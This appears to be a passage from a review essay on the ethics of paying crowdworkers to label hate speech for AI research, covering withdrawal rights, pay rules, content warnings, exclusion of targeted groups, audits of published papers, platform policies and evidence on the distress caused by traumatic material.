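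In a 2011 article, Edwards proposed contracts under which researchers could penalise people for leaving a study on a whim, but not when leaving is in their best interests. University College London's *Limits to individual choice in health research involving human subjects* explains the reasoning. One person who drops out doesn't harm any particular future patient, but missing data can leave a trial biased or inconclusive, and doctors may then prescribe a useless or harmful treatment.

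This argument is weak for annotation, because if a worker stops after 50 of 100 posts, the team can hire someone else to rate the rest. It is stronger for experiments on how people react, because withdrawals can bias the results. Suppose that 100 people read hateful posts, and that on a ten-point scale of distress, ten of them are at 9 and the other 90 are at 2. The average is 2.7, but if the ten leave before the final questionnaire, the researchers will report 2.0. A penalty might keep those ten in the study, but they have the best reason to leave. Edwards would let them leave freely but still require an explanation, and a rape survivor might prefer to read the remaining posts than tell a stranger why she wants to stop. The researchers could recover much of the missing information by asking about mood after every ten posts.

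In *Against the Inalienable Right to Withdraw from Research*, the philosopher Eric Chwang (2008) argues that people may sometimes give up their right to withdraw from a study. He imagines a safe drug so expensive that the researcher can't afford to lose a single participant. Each participant takes the drug and wears a clip on one finger for five minutes. The study can go ahead only if they all promise to keep the clip on, and Chwang sees nothing wrong with letting them promise. People give up similar small freedoms whenever they sign a lease or take a job. Chwang is defending a moral claim about such cases and does not propose a change in the law.

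The most serious objection to Chwang concerns bargaining power. If workers may waive a limit on the working day, employers can make the waiver a condition of every job, and soon the limit protects nobody. Chwang replies that researchers lack employers' power because they struggle to recruit participants, most of whom can live comfortably without taking part. In a footnote, he makes an exception for people who participate in research as a full-time job. Crowdworkers who live on what they earn from such tasks resemble these people, so his argument doesn't support asking them for a waiver.

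Schaefer and Wertheimer (2010), in *The Right to Withdraw from Research*, ask why the right should exist at all, given that people can bind themselves in most other areas of life. One popular answer is that consent to research, like consent to sex, must continue throughout. They object that this would also free a furniture maker who has agreed to deliver 500 beds to a hotel by June and will owe a penalty if they are late. They therefore look for features that set research apart, and find five:

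- researchers know more about the study than participants do;
- participants can't predict how burdensome it will feel;
- researchers can recruit spare participants, but participants can't insure themselves against a bad experience;
- society gives people's bodies special protection;
- the right helps the public to trust research.

Four of the five arguments apply to hate speech annotation. The research team has seen posts that the worker has not, nobody can predict how the eightieth post will affect the worker, replacement raters are cheap to hire, and a scandal would damage trust. The fifth, concern for the body, is weak here because reading a post isn't physically invasive.

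Schaefer and Wertheimer leave open whether participants may waive the right to withdraw where the reasons for it are weak. In their example, patients who receive an experimental treatment agree to complete questionnaires after 1, 6 and 12 months. Researchers might require a deposit that patients lose if they don't reply, since filling in a form carries no new risk. By the same reasoning, a team could make a bonus depend on answering the follow-up questionnaire about mood, but it should not ask anyone to promise to read all 100 posts.

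These arguments concern leaving a study and don't automatically cover withdrawing answers already given. Helgesson and Johnsson (2005), in *The right to withdraw consent to research on biobank samples*, examined the same question for stored blood and tissue. They found that ethical guidelines granted the right without explicitly arguing for it, but that the arguments against it were inconclusive. Schaefer and Wertheimer think control over data needs a separate justification, such as privacy, because information about a person isn't part of the person's body.

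Withdrawal also has a practical limit. Melham and colleagues explain that once a biobank has shared data, it may be unable to trace the copies, and nobody can remove one person's contribution from a published total. The Swedish biobank LifeGene therefore offers three levels of withdrawal: no further contact, no further access and no further use. An annotation team could similarly promise to delete a worker's ratings on request until it releases the dataset, and say plainly that it can't do so afterwards.

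### What a worker loses by leaving

Suppose the hate speech task pays $6 for an hour's work, and a worker leaves after half an hour, having rated 50 of the 100 posts.

| Payment rule | Pay on leaving | Extra pay for rating the other 50 | Hourly rate for the remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay unless finished | $0 | $6 | $12 |
| Pro rata pay | $3 | $3 | $6 |
| Full pay | $6 | $0 | $0 |

If the team pays only for finished tasks, the financial pressure to continue grows as the worker reads more hateful material. In a one-hour task that pays $6 for reading 100 posts, a worker who has read 90 will earn the whole $6 for the last six minutes, a rate of $60 an hour. Under pro rata pay, the rate stays at $6 an hour throughout. If workers receive full pay even when they withdraw, they have no financial reason to continue.

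Schaefer and Wertheimer deny that the no-pay rule penalises anyone. Someone free to quit a job without penalty can't expect wages for work they didn't do, and researchers needn't pay participants in the first place. With a fixed budget, the rule also benefits those who finish. Suppose a team has $600 for 100 participants, and 20 leave halfway. If it pays only the 80 who finish, each receives $7.50. Under pro rata pay, those who finish get about $6.67 and those who leave about $3.33.

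Relias Media, a publisher for health professionals, reports the opposite view, that refusing an agreed payment is a penalty. The two sides may mean different things by "agreed". If the form promises $6 for a completed task, a worker who leaves early loses nothing that the team agreed to pay. Regulations protect only benefits to which participants are "otherwise entitled", so a researcher who promises less can avoid being accused of penalising them.

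The distinction between a penalty and a lost benefit may not reassure participants. In *Comprehension of informed consent and voluntary participation in registration cohorts*, people preparing for an HIV vaccine trial in Tanzania said there was no penalty for leaving. But they also said they would lose health insurance, medical check-ups and free condoms, which they stressed were important for their commercial sex work. A review board should ask whether the loss is large enough to keep people in a study they want to leave, even if the researchers don't call it a penalty.

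Schaefer and Wertheimer's example also weakens the case for the no-pay rule in annotation. They compare a participant who drops out to a painter who abandons a portrait halfway, and say the client needn't pay because half a portrait may be worthless. But a rating of one post is useful even if the worker never rates the next one. A team that keeps the 50 ratings has received half of what it wanted and should pay at least $3. The portrait is a better comparison for an experiment that measures mood before and after the whole session, because half a session may produce nothing usable.

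Full pay goes further than pro rata pay because workers lose no money by leaving. But people could open the task, leave at once and collect $6. If a tenth of the 500 workers did so, the team would lose $300 from a budget of $3,000. That loss seems acceptable when the posts include death threats, but pro rata pay is probably enough for mildly rude comments.

Payment can also cause problems at recruitment. Sen and colleagues warn that high pay may lead poor people to ignore the risks, or to hide facts that would exclude them. Schaefer and Wertheimer set a stricter test, under which pay is an undue inducement only when it distorts people's judgement of the risks. Paying someone $50 to mow a lawn, for example, is not an undue inducement merely because they wouldn't do it for nothing. Their test is better suited to crowdwork, because cutting the fee to $2 would not protect a worker who needs the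 money and would pay that worker less for the same distress.

They take more seriously the worry that people overestimate their chances of finishing, as shoppers overestimate their chances of claiming a rebate. They propose telling participants how many people usually withdraw. A team studying hate speech could run a small pilot and include the withdrawal rate in the advertisement.

A worker who leaves may also lose future work. Sen and colleagues say that leaving should not affect a participant's pay or eligibility for later studies, and they cite Schaefer and Wertheimer in support. But Schaefer and Wertheimer argue that researchers may withhold pay from people who leave and may turn away applicants who have left earlier studies. For someone who relies on a platform for income, exclusion could cost far more than $6. It would also make the right to leave less of a reason to join. Patients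 interviewed for *Decision-making and autonomy among participants in early-phase cancer immunotherapy trials* called the ability to leave a "failsafe" that made it easier to take the risk.

### When honesty changes the results

When full disclosure would spoil a study, Sen and colleagues allow deception on terms close to the Belmont Report's. But researchers can often withhold their hypothesis and still warn participants about the harm. The hate speech team, for example, can tell workers that the posts are hateful without saying that it plans to compare ratings from left-wing and right-wing workers.

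The conflict is harder to avoid when the warning affects the data. People who expect hate may see more of it, and those whom the posts would hurt most may decline to take part. Suppose the team invites 1,000 people, 100 of them from the group under attack. If half of that group and a tenth of everyone else decline after reading a detailed warning, the sample will contain 50 members of the group among 860 people, or about 6 per cent instead of 10.

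If half the people invited to a hate speech study decline after learning what the task involves, their refusal shows that the information mattered to their decision. A vaguer consent form would recruit people who would have refused had they known, and although a debriefing can correct a false belief, it can't undo the experience of reading a threat. This problem remains even if, as a researcher could argue, a clear warning removes the people whose answers matter most and so causes the study to underestimate how much hate speech hurts.

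The participants have the stronger argument, and researchers can address much of the remaining problem in other ways. To restore the group's share of the sample, the team can invite more of its members and give them all the same warning. If half accept, the team would need to invite about 180 to recruit 90, which is 10 per cent of a sample of 900.

Sen and colleagues discuss broad consent for studies in which a warning would change how people respond. Participants agree in advance to a range of studies without knowing the details of each. For example, someone could agree to see hateful content in one of several tasks over a month without knowing which. That preserves some surprise, but people who agree to "research involving social behavior" in general, an example from Sen and colleagues, haven't agreed to read threats. When researchers can't ask individuals for consent, as in the Reddit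 experiment, Sen and colleagues suggest asking a community's moderators for permission, but don't regard this as a substitute for the researchers' own responsibility.

### Protecting people by leaving them out

A team could also reduce harm by excluding the people most likely to suffer it. Medical researchers often exclude children, pregnant women and people with existing illnesses from challenge trials. Sen and colleagues want online studies to include diverse participants, but also to avoid targeting vulnerable people without good reason. These aims conflict in hate speech research.

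Excluding raters from the targeted group could make the labels less accurate. Suppose that 80 per cent of the group recognises a coded insult, but only 20 per cent of other people do. Five people rate each post, and the team labels it hateful if at least three of them say it is. With no raters from the group, the insult has about a 6 per cent chance of being labelled hateful. The chance rises to 15 per cent with one rater from the group and 65 per cent with three. A classifier trained on outsiders' labels would probably learn that the insult is harmless, and people in the group would go on seeing it.

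Assigning posts to raters from the group under attack makes the labels more accurate, but it also exposes those raters to more attacks on their own group. Suppose a tenth of the 10,000 posts attack Muslims, and the team wants three Muslim raters for each of these 1,000 posts. If it has 60 Muslim workers, each must read 50 attacks on Muslims, five times as many as the roughly ten they would see in 100 posts assigned at random.

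Supporters of exclusion can argue that a worker's agreement isn't enough, since someone who needs $6 may accept a task that will hurt them, and the researchers and the platform get most of the benefit. Opponents can answer that turning away all Muslims treats every one of them as fragile, denies them paid work and leaves outsiders to decide what counts as an attack on them. Edwards's complaint about screening out people who may drop out applies here too, although the excluded workers lose wages and influence instead of medical treatment.

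Sen and colleagues suggest a way to narrow the disagreement. They note that vulnerability depends on circumstances rather than being a fixed property of a group, and they want researchers to identify and change those circumstances. In annotation, these include having no other income, being unable to skip a post and receiving no pay after leaving early. A team removes much of the reason for excluding members of targeted groups if it lets them choose their topics, limits how many attacks on their own group they read and pays them in full if they stop. Some will still decline, so the team should publish how many raters from the targeted group judged each post. Otherwise, people using the dataset can't tell whether members of that group agreed that a post was harmless or never read it.

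## What researchers and platforms do in practice: audits and interviews

Evidence of what researchers do in practice comes mainly from counts of what published papers report about their crowdworkers, and from interviews with the people who design, complete and host the tasks. Nearly all of it concerns AI research directly, so little has to be inferred from other fields.

### What published papers report

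Shmueli and colleagues reviewed the 6,776 papers that three leading language-technology conferences accepted between 2015 and 2020. In 703 of them, about one in ten, the researchers had hired crowdworkers. Only 14 of the 703 papers mention approval or an exemption from an ethics board, and 122 mention pay. Reporting of ethics review improved slightly, from no papers in 2015 or 2016 to five of the 180 crowdsourcing papers in 2020.

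Some of the other 689 teams may have had ethics review without reporting it. Almost everyone who hires crowdworkers pays them, yet only 17 per cent of the papers mention pay, which gives a rough idea of how much goes unreported. If researchers left out ethics review equally often, boards would have reviewed about 80 of the projects, less than an eighth. Even that may be too high, since teams have more reason to mention an approval than low wages.

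Hawkins and Mittelstadt (2023), in *The ethical ambiguity of AI data enrichment*, compared AI papers with papers from fields more used to studying people. They searched papers from two leading AI conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, for words such as "annotator" and "Mechanical Turk", then read each match to check that the researchers had collected crowdsourced data themselves. For comparison, they used three groups of papers that mentioned Mechanical Turk: AI articles in Springer journals, psychology articles in Springer journals, and papers from CHI, a conference on how people use computers.

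| Source and years | Crowdsourcing papers | Mention ethics review | Mention pay | Mention consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, 2018–2022 | 128 | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| NeurIPS, 2018–2021 | 143 | 10% | 24% | 8% |
| Springer AI journals, 2018–2021 | 275 | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| CHI, 2022 | 66 | 42% | 74% | 41% |
| Springer psychology journals, 2021 | 268 | 72% | 65% | 72% |

Psychologists usually study the workers themselves, whereas AI researchers mostly buy labels or ratings from them, which could explain why AI papers mention ethics review less often. To check this, Hawkins and Mittelstadt compared only papers that studied the workers' behaviour. Of these, 73 per cent in psychology mentioned ethics review, compared with 10 of 22 at NeurIPS, 24 per cent in the Springer AI journals and none of the nine at ICLR. The type of task therefore explains only part of the gap. They also could not attribute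 the gap to companies being less familiar with ethics review than universities.

In the NeurIPS figures, pure annotation projects also rarely report ethics review. Fifteen papers mention a review board, but ten of them studied behaviour. Of the 121 papers that did not study behaviour, five mention a board, or about 4 per cent. A project that hires people to label hate speech would usually belong to this group. But the counts cover all kinds of crowdsourcing, including harmless work such as comparing the quality of two images, so the rate for harmful content could be higher. The counts also stop at 2022, and habits may have changed since then.

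### What conferences ask authors to disclose

Conferences can change what authors report. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist with three questions about crowdworkers and human subjects. Authors had to say whether their paper included:

- the full instructions that participants received, with screenshots if applicable;
- any risks to participants, with links to IRB approvals if applicable;
- the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on paying participants.

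The share of crowdsourcing papers that mentioned pay rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 54 per cent in 2021, while the share that mentioned ethics review rose only from 18 to 19 per cent. The wording of the conferences' requests may explain the difference. Every team knows what it paid, but a team that doesn't regard its annotators as human subjects can decide that IRB approval is not "applicable". Researchers presumably didn't start paying their workers in 2021, so the jump in the pay figures also shows how much such audits depend on what conferences request.

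ICLR's code of ethics, introduced the same year, is broader. ICLR expects authors to assess and report the need for ethical approval when people take part "as annotators" as well as in experiments, so the code doesn't follow Kaushik and colleagues' distinction between labelling and being studied. Yet only one of 40 ICLR crowdsourcing papers in 2021 and three of 24 in 2022 mentioned ethics review. Springer requires a statement that names the committee and gives the reasons for any exemption, but in 2021 only about a fifth of its AI papers using Mechanical Turk mentioned ethics review. Such requirements seem to have little effect unless someone checks compliance before publication.

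None of these rules requires authors to report whether workers saw a content warning, could skip items or lost their pay if they left. The NeurIPS request for full instructions comes closest, because a warning would normally appear there. Shmueli and colleagues point out that some researchers print a warning at the top of a paper to protect its readers. An annotator may have read thousands of offensive examples, far more than the handful a reader may see in the paper.

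### How task designers judge and describe risk

Published papers rarely explain how anyone decided what to tell the workers. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025), in *Locating Risk*, asked 23 task designers, the people who write and post crowdsourced tasks, about this. Sixteen worked in industry and seven at universities, and all but one were in the United States. Seventeen had designed tasks involving hate speech, and nine had used violent or graphic material. In interviews of 60 to 90 minutes, each designer described a real task, including what workers read beforehand and what happened after it went online.

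The designers mostly judged risk by intuition. One assumed that crowdworkers had already seen such content and were "not getting new revelations about how the internet works", an informal version of the "daily life" argument about minimal risk. Another reviewed the content with colleagues to agree on how severe it could be. A third considered what proportion of the items was negative, and a fourth thought all designers should do their own task before posting it. None of these methods involves asking workers what they can tolerate.

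The warnings varied just as much. A data analyst thought an accurate task description made a separate warning unnecessary. Another designer put words such as "toxicity" and "minority groups" in Mechanical Turk's keyword field, and also explained in the task that it involved hate speech or stereotypes and why these might be distressing. One preferred to say only that the task might contain "sensitive or controversial material". Another described possible effects on the worker, such as fear and depression, which is closer to a risk statement than a content warning.

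Designers often chose vague wording to protect their data. One academic, whose workers labelled bias in job advertisements, wanted to tell them the general subject but worried that details would influence their answers, and in some studies would use a warning only as a last resort. Another invited workers to give opinions about a computer system without mentioning the sensitive topic at first. A third needed people who were sensitive to the material, so they left Prolific's filter for willing participants switched off, although it would have protected those people.

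Other designers thought warnings improved the data. One noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn workers properly, and suspected that people were avoiding painful memories. Qian and colleagues call the choice between disclosure and data quality a false binary. Their interviews can't establish that, because nobody compared the same task with and without a warning, but they do show that designers leave out details based on a guess.

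Arrangements for leaving also varied. One designer asked workers before the task whether they wanted to go on, and another repeated the question partway through. A third told workers that quitting would not affect them negatively, although they would lose their pay. As the previous section explained, people disagree about whether losing pay counts as a penalty, but a worker might reasonably feel misled on finding out.

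Few designers had a reliable way of noticing harm. Some looked for unusually brief answers or abandoned tasks, but boredom also produces these, and a distressed worker who answers carefully shows neither sign. One designer had stopped collecting comments because they believed workers exaggerated their difficulties. Another learned from a comment that a worker blamed the task for post-traumatic stress disorder. On one platform, workers who left early never saw the feedback form, so the designer heard only from those who finished. Another designer got around this by showing a feedback window whenever someone tried to leave.

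All seven academics said their review boards had treated their research as exempt, although offensive material does not fit the exemptions well. They described review as a hurdle at the start of a project, with no follow-up once workers had begun, though going through it seemed to make the academics think more about risk.

One company's quality department checked every part of a task before it went online. Another company had guidelines on informing workers, but a designer there said there would be "no consequences" for ignoring them. Another designer reused a supervisor's template, which already contained a warning. Some designers added warnings to prevent complaints from workers or objections from the reviewers of their papers. A published account of a warning therefore doesn't show that anyone thought about what those workers needed to know.

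The designers volunteered for the interviews and described their own conduct, so they had some reason to make it sound better than it was. Their admissions are therefore more believable than their accounts of good practice. The sample is too small to show how common any practice is. Most participants worked in universities, research groups or small organisations, so large annotation companies may do things differently.

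### Where workers, designers and platforms disagree

Workers can say whether these practices give them what they need. For *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) held hour-long sessions with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three representatives of two crowdsourcing platforms. They met each person separately so that workers could criticise designers and platforms freely. Participants described a task they knew, imagined an ideal way of disclosing its risks and commented on mock-ups. The mock-ups varied in how specific the warnings were, how much control workers had and how much help designers got in writing warnings. The researchers replaced hateful sentences with placeholders to avoid distressing anyone.

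The disagreements began at sign-up. In one mock-up, the platform asked new workers whether they would accept sensitive tasks and warned that it couldn't completely shield those who said no. One worker felt that saying no should rule out such tasks permanently. Another thought this was almost impossible, but wanted stricter enforcement for a specific category such as racism, which had harmed that worker personally. A platform's product manager said the question gives the company "some cover". So a worker may take the question as a promise of protection when the platform asks it partly to defend itself against complaints.

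Workers disagreed about filters. Three preferred to judge each task by its warning, because a filter might reduce the work available to them. Another wanted to block particular categories, and one would accept fewer tasks to protect their mental health. Some designers feared losing participants, and one predicted that most workers would switch on a filter for sensitive content. If that is right, many people now doing these tasks would rather not see them, which is a reason to offer the filter even if it slows recruitment.

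Workers and designers also wanted different things from warnings. One worker wanted to know what the images in a task showed before deciding, and another had abandoned a task because its content was too "brutal". Several designers expected details to put people off, although one said that describing a task accurately must come before worrying about how many people would take part. An executive at one platform suggested giving the odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of content, and letting workers choose between one harmful question and five extra harmless ones for the same pay. The harmless questions would be a real alternative only if the platform had enough of them, and the people most pressed for time would still have a reason to choose the harmful one.

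Warnings, however detailed, can fail if people disagree about which tasks need them. One designer took "sensitive" to mean private information about workers, while another took it to mean anything that might trigger bad memories, such as cyberbullying. A third used the notices before films on Netflix as a guide. One worker described being upset by a task not marked as sensitive, and guessed that its designer had seen nothing wrong with it. Some workers therefore wanted platforms to check warnings and punish designers who got them wrong. Several designers agreed, but one disliked the idea of being "scanned or judged".

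Workers wanted to be able to stop or skip once a task had begun. One found part of a task far too sensitive but felt there was "no option than to complete it". Several thought people who leave because of the content should receive at least part of the fee. This was one of the easier disagreements to settle, because some designers also supported partial pay, and one pointed out that the unfinished work would still be useful.

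The gap over wages was much wider. One worker earned about $12.50 an hour for such tasks, and four suggested rates between $30 and $50. A designer proposed that platforms charge 2 to 5 per cent more. Even if the worker received the full 5 per cent, it would add about 63 cents to an hourly wage of $12.50, whereas the workers' lowest suggestion would add $17.50. Another designer objected that higher pay would tempt people to ignore the warnings. A third suggested not advertising the extra money, but workers who don't know about a bonus can't consider it when deciding whether the task is worth doing.

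All three groups wanted feedback, but the workers with the most to report may be the least able to give it. One was so stressed by the end of a task that they skipped the feedback form. Some designers would pay for feedback, but another would stop asking for it if it cost money. Workers who did complain wanted a reply, and one said hearing back made them feel "heard and sane". Helplines run by other organisations were less popular. One worker thought whoever set the task should provide the support, and dismissed the usual phone number as a way for designers to feel righteous.

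Qian and colleagues spoke to only three platform representatives, too few to show what platforms in general think. The workers are also an unusual group. The researchers recruited some of them through tasks posted by designers in the study, and included only people who had done such work for at least a month. That would leave out people who quit after one bad experience, so the sessions probably understate how badly a task can go.

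### What Prolific and Mechanical Turk require

Platforms can turn some of these preferences into rules. Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?* first tells researchers to get ethics approval if their institution or company requires it. It then advises them to look through their materials as if for the first time, or ask a colleague to, because people get used to content they have worked on for weeks.

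Prolific requires a content warning. While setting up the study, the researcher chooses one of two labels, "Sensitive topics" or "Exposure to explicit or disturbing content". The form also has an optional box for keywords, but Prolific expects specific terms such as "graphic injuries" or "animal abuse" whenever the content is explicit or disturbing. It gives "Moral and immoral behavior, emotional video clips" as an example of keywords that are too vague. The study description repeats the warning in broader terms, so that the warning itself doesn't upset people, and the consent form gives the most detail.

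Next, researchers should switch on the Harmful Content filter, which limits the study to people who have said they are willing to take part in studies that "may contain harmful, graphic or upsetting content". This general agreement doesn't replace the warning for the particular study. Someone who said yes with war photographs in mind may not have been thinking of pornography, so researchers must name sexual content separately.

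Another filter identifies people who have agreed to receive false information. Researchers may hide a study's purpose from them if they explain afterwards, but may not hide what type of content participants will see. They can't, for example, describe a hate speech task as a survey about computer systems. At least on Prolific, this settles the conflict between honest warnings and unbiased data that troubled the designers.

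If Prolific finds sensitive content without a warning, it may pause the study and put the researcher's account on hold. The study can continue once the researcher adds a warning and tells the support team. A pause keeps new participants from seeing the material but doesn't help those who already have. Workers can also report a task for review.

Studies that use generative AI need extra precautions, because the researcher can't fully control what a model will produce. The consent form must warn participants about this, and the researcher should label each task by type and severity, for example as mild, moderate or extreme violence. Participants can then skip any task, and skipping must never count against them. The labels describe only what the researcher expects, so a task marked "mild" may still produce something extreme.

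Before participants submit their work, the researcher must explain the study, tell them how the study will use their data, and give them a contact for questions and suitable sources of support. Prolific also recommends an independent contact, such as the ethics board. This guidance sets no rate of pay for someone who leaves a study partway through, and the right to skip AI tasks without penalty doesn't settle what that person should be paid.

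Mechanical Turk relies more on restricting who can take a task. According to Qian and colleagues, designers can require an "adult content qualification", which limits a task to workers aged 18 or over. That may keep children away from pornography, but it doesn't tell an adult whether a task contains sexual images or racist threats. The designer has to explain that in the task itself. One of the 23 designers in the interview study found warnings easier to add on Prolific, and another feared that Mechanical Turk might lower the ranking of a task it disliked without telling the designer why. Prolific's rules are better for someone deciding whether to take part, but the interviews show that designers don't always use the tools they have.

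### What recent ethics statements promise

Some recent papers describe their precautions in more detail than the audited papers do. Their limits on exposure take such different forms that the numbers are hard to compare.

In *STEMTOX*, Swain, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) had students label 6,300 memes as toxic or normal, then sort the toxic ones into hateful, dangerous and offensive. They gave each annotator safety guidelines and no more than 50 memes a day. Three of the twelve annotators judged each meme, so each annotator saw about 1,575 memes in the first round and about 1,200 in the second, which would take about eight weeks at 50 a day. Roughly three quarters of the memes in the first round were judged toxic, and the second round contained only those memes. The cap prevented very long sessions but did not reduce the total, so it protects annotators less well if the effects build up than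 if they recover overnight.

*Directed Social Regard* reports approval from an IRB and a separate human research protection office, sought because of the toxic content and the risk to mental health. Its four temporary workers also met the researchers in groups to discuss difficult cases. At least two workers rated each of the 1,838 texts in the final dataset. If they shared the work evenly, each rated at least 919 texts in about 160 hours, or roughly six an hour. The meme annotators saw far more items, but each text here needed about 14 separate scores on average, so the workers had to spend much longer on it. A limit on hours would therefore have protected them more than a daily limit on items.

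The 104 Prolific workers in *Activating the Annotator* each labelled only ten posts, none of which contained slurs or calls for harm. They knew the content might be offensive, and they could withdraw at any point. But they had to write at least 50 words about each post, and 60 of them first talked to a chatbot about their own experiences. That conversation lasted at most five turns and wound down gently in the last one. This could ease the strain of talking about discrimination, but not the strain of reading hostile comments afterwards. At the end of the session, participants read how other people had judged the same posts and wrote about what in their own background had led them to a different view.

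An ethics board may approve a project without considering the annotators. It may focus on the privacy of the people who wrote the posts. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (Zaghouani, 2026), a retrospective on twenty years of work on Arabic language data, proposes that before labelling begins, any mental health project should have approval that covers annotators' wellbeing as well as data collection. The same condition would make sense for hate speech projects.

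An ethics statement describes what a team offered, but workers may not have felt able to use it. Some may have stayed for the money despite having the right to withdraw. A statement may also omit protections that the team did offer, such as letting workers skip posts. Researchers could make these statements much more informative by reporting how many people left early, how many items workers skipped, what they were paid and how many asked for help.

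## How much harm exposure does: surveys of participants and workers

Review boards, like task designers, have often judged risk by imagining how a study would feel to them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Assessing Trauma and its Effects Without Distress*, the trauma researcher Elana Newman describes a board that objected to a study with questions about sexual abuse because its members would not want their own relatives to answer them. Newman showed the board how many people had refused to take part in similar studies or needed a referral, but its members did not change their minds. Newman then began to measure how participants react. Many other psychologists have done the same, but mostly with people who answered questions about their own past, whereas AI studies usually show people new material.

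### Questions about past trauma

Many boards worry about questions on past trauma. Jaffe, Hein and DiLillo, in *How Concerned Are Institutional Review Boards About Trauma-Related Research?*, surveyed 123 trauma researchers, nearly all of them in the United States. Seventy-four, or 60 per cent, said a board had raised concerns about asking participants such questions, and 17 said a board had refused to approve a study for that reason. These figures count researchers rather than applications, so someone whose board raised concerns about one application in twenty counts the same as someone whose board raised them every time. Researchers with a grievance may also have been more likely to respond.

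The most common worry was that questions about trauma would "re-traumatize" people, perhaps badly enough for them to need treatment. Twelve researchers said their boards had required detailed emergency plans, and six said a clinician had to be on site. Another six said their boards preferred them to ask the most sensitive questions in an interview, which rules out an online survey. This preference may do more harm than good, because interviews seem to upset people more than questionnaires do.

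*Does it hurt to ask?* (Jaffe, DiLillo and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis, pooled 70 samples with 73,959 adults. Trauma research caused some immediate distress, but not extreme distress. People with a history of trauma or with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more distressed than others, particularly in studies that used interviews. Men and women reacted alike. Participants, including those with trauma or PTSD, generally found the experience positive and did not regret it. In *Study* (2015), a University of Nebraska-Lincoln news release about the work, Jaffe described the distress as low to moderate and the benefit as moderate to high.

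Jefferson, Stanhope and colleagues (2021), in *A scoping review of recommendations in the English language on conducting research*, also concluded that trauma research is not inherently harmful. Their review adds less evidence than its 145 articles might suggest, because its aim was to collect advice for researchers and only 13 of the articles were experiments.

Under the minimal-risk standard, a board has to compare a study's distress with that of daily life. Yeater and colleagues (2012), in *Trauma and Sex Surveys Meet Minimal Risk Standards*, asked participants to make that comparison. They gave 504 undergraduates either questionnaires about trauma and sex or tests of vocabulary and abstract reasoning. The students who answered the sensitive questions reported slightly more negative emotion, but they also reported more positive emotion, more benefit and less mental effort. Both groups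 rated every ordinary stressor on a list as more distressing than the study. Extreme reactions were rare, but an experiment of this size can't rule out very rare ones. If half the students answered the sensitive questions, a reaction that affects one person in 500 would more likely than not have been absent from the results.

Another weakness of small experiments is that they may find no significant difference because they had too few participants to detect one. Paing, O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Does Answering Survey Questions About Mental Health Cause Distress?*, therefore tested whether any effect was small enough to ignore. They decided in advance that an effect below 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) would be too small to matter in practice. In their first experiment, 337 people recruited through Prolific answered questions about anxiety and depression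 as well as neutral questions. Their distress was 0.10 standard deviations higher after the sensitive questions, probably a real but very small effect. In a second experiment with 871 people, the effect of questions about trauma symptoms was also below 0.2 standard deviations.

Averages can still hide a small group who react badly. A rise of 0.10 standard deviations could mean that everyone felt very slightly worse, or that one person in twenty became two standard deviations more distressed while nobody else changed. In the 500-worker hate speech project, one in twenty would be 25 people.

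Estimates of how many people react badly vary widely. *Developing Guidelines for Conducting Stigma Research With Transgender and Nonbinary Individuals* cites a meta-analysis of trauma research in which about a quarter of adults reported unexpected upset, unwanted thoughts or some other distressing effect. The middle half of the results ranged from 4 to 50 per cent, so an ethics board can't assume that the average applies to a particular study. Far fewer people are both unexpectedly upset and sorry they took part, but Newman reports that researchers have found no way to identify them in advance. Newman's consent forms say that most people find the research a positive experience and that a few are more upset than they expected.

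Boards should also treat distress and regret as separate questions. *The Burden of Research on Trauma for Respondents* describes earlier work with 100 women who had PTSD after violence and were seeking psychotherapy. Over three days of assessment, 8 per cent found the questionnaires distressing, 19 per cent the clinical interview, and 53 per cent talking about the trauma. Even so, 95 per cent were willing to do something similar again. These women were about to start treatment, and other survivors value being understood or helping fellow victims. A crowdworker paid $6 to rate insults gets none of these benefits, so the reassuring findings about regret may not hold for annotation.

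Almost all of this evidence comes from people who agreed to take part. In *Rethinking Sexual Trauma Research*, a survey of university students in Northern Ireland, victims of sexual trauma reported no more drawbacks than other students. The recruitment advertisements named the topic. The researchers suggest this may have prepared participants for the questions, but it could also have kept away the students who expected to find them most painful.

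The findings on trauma questions apply best to AI studies that ask people about themselves, as the chatbot in *Activating the Annotator* did. Based on these findings, a board could expect such a conversation to cause mild, brief distress in most people and more distress in some. The board would need other evidence to judge the effects of the labelling.

### Violent films and fiction

Jaffe and DiLillo's results don't show how harmful annotation is, because their explanation for those results may not apply to it. They point out that talking about a trauma is different from living through it, and that research participants face no actual threat. But an annotator who reads a death threat is having a new experience rather than recalling an old one, and if the threat is against people of the annotator's own religion, the person who wrote it may still mean it.

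Psychologists have measured reactions to new material with the trauma film paradigm, in which they show volunteers a film of serious violence and record how they feel, often for a week afterwards. *No more than discomfort* (2023) compared such a film with a pleasant film and with cognitive tasks. People who saw the violent film generally reported low to moderate negative emotion and moderate benefits, and said taking part was no worse than everyday stress.

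Other experiments have produced much stronger reactions. In *Differential Effects of Poor Recall and Memory Disjointedness on Trauma Symptoms*, Sachschal, Woodward and colleagues (2019) showed 60 people a ten-minute rape scene from a feature film and 30 people a conversation about language in Quebec. On a scale where 100 meant the worst distress they had ever felt, those who saw the rape scene averaged 70 and the others averaged below 1. In a daily diary over the next week, the first group recorded an average of five unwanted memories of their film, and the other group recorded almost none.

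Those five memories were unevenly spread across participants. The standard deviation was about seven, and since nobody can have fewer than zero memories, many people had few and some had many. Meister, Rosi-Andersen and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of doxycycline on intrusive experimental trauma memory*, showed a 13-minute scene from the same film to healthy women in a drug trial, and 92 per cent had at least one intrusive memory in the following week. The drug did not reduce the number of memories. One woman withdrew during the film.

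These reactions seem to fade quickly. According to *Experimental trauma rapidly modifies functional connectivity*, symptoms after such films last for hours or days and decline within a week, unlike those of PTSD. Sachschal and colleagues' results are consistent with this but can't confirm it, because their final questionnaire asked about the past seven days as a whole. Someone who recovered by the third day could get the same score as someone who still felt bad on the seventh.

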